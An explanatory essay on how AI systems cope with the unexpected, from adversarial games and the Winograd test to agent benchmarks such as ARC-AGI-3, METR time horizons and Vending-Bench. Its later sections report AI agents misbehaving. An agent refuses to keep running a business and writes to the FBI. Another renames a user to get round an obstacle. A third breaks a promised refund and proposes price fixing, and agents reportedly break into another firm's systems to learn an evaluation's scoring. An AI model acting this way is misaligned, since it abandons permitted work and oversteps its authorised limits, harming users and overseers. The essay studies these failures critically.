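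These games provide little evidence of how often a program fails by accident, because the attackers played huge numbers of games to find a weakness, whereas an obstacle such as a fence in the desert is not chosen to exploit one. But they do show that a system can be excellent on average and still make gross errors. No published defence appears to have withstood a newly trained attacker since.

### Surprises on purpose

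These experiments measured how badly a system did after a change. DARPA wanted systems that would notice the change and adapt, and in 2019 it announced a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that the programme defined novelty as a violation of the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. This is close to the Maryland group's idea of an anomaly, since both depend on what the system expects.

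A working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Teams also graded them as easy, medium or hard. The classification helped evaluators cover many kinds of surprise instead of testing whichever ones came to mind. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to military settings and listed three abilities to measure: detecting a novelty, characterising it and accommodating it. These correspond closely to the steps of the metacognitive loop.

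One of the test worlds was the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how evaluators kept a library of 45 to 50 novelties secret from the teams so that they couldn't program responses to specific ones. A novelty might add a new class of thing to the game, change an attribute of an existing thing, or alter how the game was represented. The evaluators measured how much the agent's share of wins changed and required the agent to signal when it was confident that something had changed.

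*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one team's results from an independent evaluation. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple programs. The evaluators introduced a novelty in one game and kept it in every later game.

| Novelty | Detected by the team's agent | Detected by best competitor | Games won by the team's agent | Games won by best competitor |
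|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76% | 64% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

Four equally good players would each win 25 per cent of games, so hard new classes removed almost all of the agent's advantage. It won more often than usual after the hard changes of representation, though it detected fewer than a third of them. Missing a change does no harm if the old strategy still works. The agent detected twice as many of the new classes as its competitor did but won fewer games, so detecting a change was not enough to deal with it.

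SAIL-ON was a better test of coping with the unexpected than most, because independent evaluators kept the surprises secret. But the teams knew a surprise might come and built their agents to look for one. The agents could also lose dozens of games while adjusting, whereas a driverless car can't safely fail that many times.

### What happened to the common-sense test

Lenat had claimed that statistics could never determine who "they" referred to in a sentence about police, demonstrators and feared violence. His example was a variant of one that Terry Winograd published in 1972. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed turning such sentences into a test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems came to pass the test.

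Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. For example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, meaning the trophy, or because "it" is too small, meaning the suitcase. A program sees one version, chosen at random, and picks the noun that the pronoun refers to. A trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the most recent noun, is right half the time. The designers tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by checking which words often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast".

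At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than guessing. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance to 2018, at 57.1 per cent. Language models then solved the test within about a year, after their developers gave them extra training on similar pronoun problems. The best score on the standard set of 273 sentences rose from 72.5 per cent in May 2019 to 90.1 per cent by November.

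Kocijan and colleagues, who included some of the test's creators, concluded that solving it didn't demonstrate common sense. Several people had predicted this, although critics of Cyc might call it changing the standard after models had met it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that clever engineers would beat the test without solving the problem of understanding. It was also hard to check that a pair couldn't be solved from word patterns, partly because nobody had specified which body of text to count them in. The scores refute Lenat's claim about what statistics could achieve, but they don't show whether a model that handles the 273 test sentences would handle an everyday situation that nobody had described in a sentence.

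### Forty-four kiwis

One way to test a language model is to change a problem slightly and see whether the answer changes with it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, did this with a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 problems into templates, produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers but the same reasoning, and tested 25 models.

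Changing the names in the problems had little effect on scores, and changing the numbers had more. One small model's scores varied by about 15 points between its best and worst sets of 100 questions. Chance alone could produce a spread this large. A model with an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18. But the sets contain versions of the same problems, and someone who understood a problem would be expected to solve nearly all its versions. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered sets, so the originals may have been in the training data. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, scored almost as well on the altered problems as on the originals.

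Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more, by up to 65 per cent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Even o1-preview, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, did significantly worse on problems with such remarks. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark generally didn't help.

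Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The errors fit that explanation, since most remarks in school problems call for an operation. But pupils learn this pattern too, and the models were compared with an imagined pupil who understands arithmetic, not with real pupils. The results show at most that the models of 2024 were bad at ignoring irrelevant information.

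Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so these scores don't describe the leading models of 2026. But a high score on a fixed set of harder problems doesn't show that rewording no longer matters. *From Pixels to Prompts* points out that tests of vision-language models rarely vary the wording of questions systematically, so it is hard to tell how well the models handle natural paraphrases.

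In breadth, though, language models have come much closer to Lenat's goal than Cyc did. Cyc's staff had to write down that dead people can't hear news. A language model picks up an enormous number of such facts from text that assumes them. A current model asked about a cholera patient would almost certainly mention replacing fluids, because medical texts repeat this advice constantly. That corrects MYCIN's most famous mistake, but it doesn't address MYCIN's inability to detect when a case was outside its knowledge.

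### Confidence on unfamiliar ground

A model could in principle report its limits through its confidence. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. A common measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and calculates

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − confidence|).

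The X-ray model described earlier has a calibration error of zero on its training hospitals. At the new hospital the error is 0.5 × |80 − 98.7| + 0.5 × |20 − 82.6|, or about 41 points. The model computes its confidence as before, but the relationship that justified that confidence no longer holds. Good calibration on familiar data therefore does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data, where users most need the warning.

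Recent work on models that combine images and text has found milder versions of this. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after developers adapted it to some categories of images. Across ten sets of images, the average calibration error on new categories rose from 4.4 to 5.6 points, while accuracy fell by only about one point. Adapting a model to some categories can make its confidence slightly less reliable on others.

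Another approach adds a separate check. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that records what the model's internal features normally look like for each category, then flags images whose features don't fit. Of the methods compared, it was the best at catching errors on the rebuilt ImageNet test and on artificially corrupted images. It was less effective on naturally difficult photographs, which differ much more from the training data. Because the check relies on examples of what is normal, it is, like the model it monitors, less reliable on images unlike those examples.

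A shift in conditions can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests models that locate objects in scenes containing a printed patch designed to mislead them. On familiar images, the patches made one model, InternVL3-2B, fail in 57.7 per cent of cases, and in 98 per cent of these failures it reported no object. A vehicle's other software can respond to a missing answer. On driving images from Waymo, which were unlike those used to design the patches, the failure rate fell to 35.4 per cent, but the model reported no object in only about 13 per cent of the failures. In most of the others, it put the object in the wrong place or reported a different one, and the software that receives such an answer cannot tell that it is wrong. The model was therefore harder to supervise on the Waymo images, even though it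 failed less often.

These results concern image models, and text models may behave differently. Researchers score both kinds with tests such as ImageNet, Winograd and arithmetic, which give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a model can never score better by declining to answer than by guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the probability p of being right was above 0.75, because p − 3(1 − p) is positive only then. SAIL-ON was unusual in testing both parts of McCarthy's definition of brittleness, because it measured whether an agent signalled a change as well as whether it won.

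## Agents on long and unfamiliar tasks, 2023–2026

From 2023, developers began connecting language models to web browsers, code editors and company accounts and letting them carry out whole tasks. A wrong guess matters more for such an agent than for a model taking a test, because the agent may base its next fifty actions on it. These agents have much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted machines to have, and they can act on it, so they are a good test of whether broad knowledge helps a machine when its plan fails.

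### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or mouse clicks. The model outputs some reasoning and a tool request. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending. Shunyu Yao and colleagues popularised this cycle of reasoning, action and observation in a 2022 paper under the name ReAct.

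Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to Leeds for a ten o'clock meeting, for at most £60. The agent picks the 7:15 and tries to pay, but the website shows that the fare has risen to £85. No separate component compares the fare with the budget, so the agent notices the problem only if the model addresses it in the text it generates next. The repair is whatever the model then requests, perhaps a slower train. The Maryland group's monitor divided this work between separate parts, but here one model does it all by generating text. The model can draw on a great deal of knowledge about trains and fares, but nothing forces it to check anything. If the website books the wrong day without an error message, the agent can't detect the mistake unless it opens the confirmation.

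The agent's aim is also just part of the text the model reads. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can exceed it. The harness may then drop the oldest text or have the model summarize it, which is called compaction. Some agents also keep notes in a file. A summary such as "book a train to Leeds for the ten o'clock meeting" keeps the aim but omits the £60 limit, so the agent might pay £85 and count this as a successful repair.

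### What catching mistakes is worth

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single uncorrected slip ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it catches and repairs nine slips in ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and its chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. In general, for n steps, a slip rate s and a share c of slips that the agent repairs,

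chance of success = (1 − s(1 − c))ⁿ.

| Slips repaired (1% slip rate) | 100 steps | 250 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes can attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Making a tenth as many mistakes would help it as much, but its developers would have to prevent each kind of mistake in advance.

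Some evidence suggests that recovering from mistakes has mattered in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, found that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

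The formula assumes that every slip can be repaired and that slips are independent. An agent can rewrite a file, but it can't take back an email sent by mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested whether slips are independent. They gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, leaving them only to keep a running total. They then inserted errors into the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the later steps became. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. For the other models, 37 per cent would be too optimistic, because the first slip makes a second more likely.

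### Games without instructions

To test agents in unfamiliar settings, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, hired developers to invent 135 small video games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. A game qualified only if at least two out of ten members of the public completed it on their first attempt. Most of the games are private, so AI developers can't train models on them directly.

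The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The foundation caps the score slightly above the human level and gives later levels more weight. If people need 10 actions to complete a level, an agent that needs 20 scores 25 per cent for it, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. The scoring penalises an agent that tries everything until something works.

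When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The scoring exaggerates the gap between the model and people, because an agent that finished every level with five times as many actions as people would score only 4 per cent. Still, Opus 4.6 clearly learned very little about most of the games. A harness that researchers had tailored to some of the public games raised its score on a version of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but left it at 0 on another. The researchers had supplied the understanding themselves, and it applied only to games like those they had seen.

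ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score under the standard conditions had reached 62.7 per cent by September. Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, achieved this with a harness that passes on only the notes the model chooses to write. Astra wrote these in its own shorthand, recording positions, rules and unfinished plans. With a second harness, it scored 99.9 per cent.

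The harnesses differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew long enough, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older text instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

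| Model | Games | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | private | official harness | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | reasoning kept, old text summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | private | notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | private | reasoning kept, old text summarised | 99.9% |

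The 99.9 per cent shows that Astra can learn the rules and goals of an unfamiliar game efficiently if it can keep its earlier reasoning. In another run with this harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It still scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning setting switched off, so memory seems to have mattered more on these games than extra thinking before each move.

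Sol's 7.8 per cent came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison for Astra is 62.7 per cent, not 99.9. That is still a huge gain in a few months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared 7.8 with 99.9. The claim that people can solve every game means only that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

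ARC Prize noted that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. The grid does not change while the agent thinks, and a bad move rarely does lasting harm. Every game can be solved, so an agent could score 100 per cent without having to recognise that a task is beyond it. The run that scored 99.9 per cent was also expensive, at $18,817 or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received roughly $13 per game they attempted.

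### Two hours or twenty-five minutes

METR uses a time horizon to measure how long a task an agent can handle. It pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon as the shorter length at which it is still at 80. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, since the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

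For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the first figure was 2 hours 17 minutes and the second 25 minutes, according to METR's report as relayed by a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Someone willing to accept one failure in five could therefore give the model tasks less than a fifth as long as someone willing to accept one in two. A curve of METR's type that passes through both points is

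chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/137)^0.815),

where t is the human time in minutes. For a task that takes a person eight hours, it gives a chance of about 26 per cent. Extending it the other way gives a 99 per cent horizon of only half a minute. METR doesn't publish such a figure, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure it properly, but the calculation shows how misleading it would be to call GPT-5 a model that could do two-hour jobs.

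The two figures also suggest that some tasks were much harder for GPT-5 than others of the same length. If every minute of work had carried the same risk of failure, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes would have had an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes, rather than 25. METR found this variation among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with the last group.

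METR also cautions that its tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over months. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR adds that horizons for other kinds of work may be far longer or shorter. By May 2026 the test was too easy to measure the best models accurately, and METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

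Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon falls within that range, where a slight improvement in a model could lengthen its horizon a lot.

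Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published that November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

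Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI with projections based on METR's chart. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than projected. Naam is arguing for a position, and his comparison covers only a few months at one company. But an office task with unclear instructions is more like the surprises that defeated earlier systems than a coding problem with an automatic check is.

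### An hour and a half at a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests agents on ordinary computer work. The median of its 108 professional tasks takes a person about 1.6 hours, and most tasks require information from at least two programs or websites. An agent needs more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. An agent that made an unrecoverable error on 1 per cent of steps would complete about three-quarters of 30-step tasks but only 8 per cent of 250-step ones.

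Some tasks also require the agent to ask for information or permission. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested a new harness on these tasks, a simulated user answered the questions. This lets researchers measure whether asking for help leads to a completed task, which tests with complete instructions can't do. But a simulated user is always available and replies at once. In that study, the same model played both the agent and the user, and a model may find its own questions easier to understand than a busy manager would.

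OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit as well as a score for complete success. The distinction is useful because an agent can fill in most of a form correctly and still order the wrong goods.

### Running a vending machine

Running a shop is a better test of whether an agent keeps pursuing its goal, because no single decision is difficult but the consequences build up over months. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and has to order stock by email, set prices, refill the machine and pay a fee of $2 a day. It can keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases, because a full run is far too long for its context window.

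Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task once. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had at least one run that went badly wrong.

One of Claude's failures began when it assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come. It tried to stock the machine and failed because the goods weren't there yet. It could have waited a few hours or checked for a delivery notice. Instead it concluded that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging the daily fee. Claude treated the fee as theft and wrote to the FBI, and later it refused to continue the business at all. It had detected a real anomaly but explained it wrongly, and in each later message it added to that explanation instead of testing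 it.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the point at which the context window filled up, which counts against the obvious explanation that the agents ran out of memory. The agents' notes may have preserved the facts, but keeping notes didn't make the agents return to the original question of how to earn money from a vending machine.

Anthropic tried the same job in a real shop. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items. But it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed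 out that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic and received the staff discount, Claude agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

In a second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking customers and stock largely eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose financial discipline, but this helped much less. The second agent approved most requests for lenient treatment, perhaps because it was built on the same model as the first.

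A second, harder version of Vending-Bench lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported an average final balance of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, a record at the time, up from about $5,500 for the best model in November 2025. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Still, the agents could now keep a simulated business going for a year, whereas models from early 2025 often failed within a few months.

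*AutoVend* (October 2026) gives a single agent 20 vending machines, in places such as factories and housing estates, that share a warehouse. Each restocking visit costs money, so the agent has to decide which machines are worth a trip. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. The program couldn't negotiate with a supplier or answer a complaint, but it applied the same rules on the last day as on the first. In a business made up of repeated decisions, that consistency can matter more than general knowledge.

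### Noticing errors, asking and stopping

Claude's letter to the FBI raises the question of how well models check their own work. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed identical errors either in a user's message or in a model's own unfinished answer. The models often corrected the error in the user's message but continued from the same error in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. The models therefore knew enough to correct the error, but nothing had prompted them to look for it. This fits the Maryland group's view that a small monitoring step can make existing abilities much more useful. Models trained to reason at length did better, and their reasoning often includes words like "wait".

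Some developers have built the prompt into the harness. In one version of the ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra could write and run its own programs, and for a game with moving guards it wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is very close to the expectation Anderson and Perlis wanted for their desert vehicle, except that the agent supplied it. *Continual Harness*, by Seth Karten, describes another agent for these games, which gives each stored note a confidence level from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule that several observations have confirmed). The levels are meant to stop an early guess from directing everything that follows, which is roughly what went wrong with the vending-machine agent.

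These checks work best when feedback comes quickly. In a game, an agent sees the effect of a move at once, but an agent that misunderstands a request may not find out until the user reads the finished work, so it has to recognise beforehand that the request is unclear. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing details from software problems. Models that asked the user for them did much better, but most models rarely asked unless encouraged to and had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones.

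Agents now ask for clarification more often in everyday use. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is encouraging, but the company was studying its own product, and the analysis doesn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

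Stopping is harder to learn, because training mostly rewards answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information. Extra training in reasoning made models better at mathematics, but on average it made them 24 per cent worse at declining to answer. Training that helps an agent work through difficult problems may therefore make it less likely to recognise impossible ones. Poor calibration on unfamiliar material, which also affects image models, adds to the difficulty.

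### When persistence goes too far

An agent that never gives up may get past an obstacle it should have respected. In a small example from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a test that simulates a software firm, an agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question but couldn't find that person in the company's chat program. It renamed another user to match and carried on. This was inventive, but it defeated the purpose of asking that colleague.

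Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in the vending simulation, where its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. It promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it because every dollar counted. In a version with several competing shops, it also proposed that they fix their prices. Unlike the 2025 agent, which had lost track of its goal, Opus 4.6 pursued its goal consistently but disregarded limits that any shop owner would take for granted. The instructions did not state those limits, and their wording invited the behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real shop.

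The problem has also appeared outside simulations. METR reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI was evaluating in July had exceeded their authorised scope and broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

A fault and a prohibition can look alike to an agent, because both appear as a message that an action failed. A person who can't open a colleague's file usually knows whether the computer is broken or the file is private. An agent may also know this if someone asks, but it has to consider the question unprompted before it looks for another way in. Training on automatically scored tasks gives it little reason to do so, since a run that stops at a boundary normally counts as a failure. METR's reviewers therefore check suspicious runs by hand for cases in which an agent got the score without doing the task.

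More capable models haven't reliably been better at this. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what its user wanted, and often expanded the task beyond the request. This is one experienced user's assessment, combined with the reactions he collected, and not a measurement, but it matches the pattern in METR's update, in which models were weakest where success depended on judgement.

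Developers can enforce some limits outside the model. A payment card with a £60 limit would stop the train agent from paying £85 even if its summary omitted the budget. For actions that no fixed limit covers, the harness can ask a person for approval, but people get tired of approving. Anthropic's analysis found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each action. This requires them to notice trouble in time, which Bainbridge thought people do badly when a machine normally works well.
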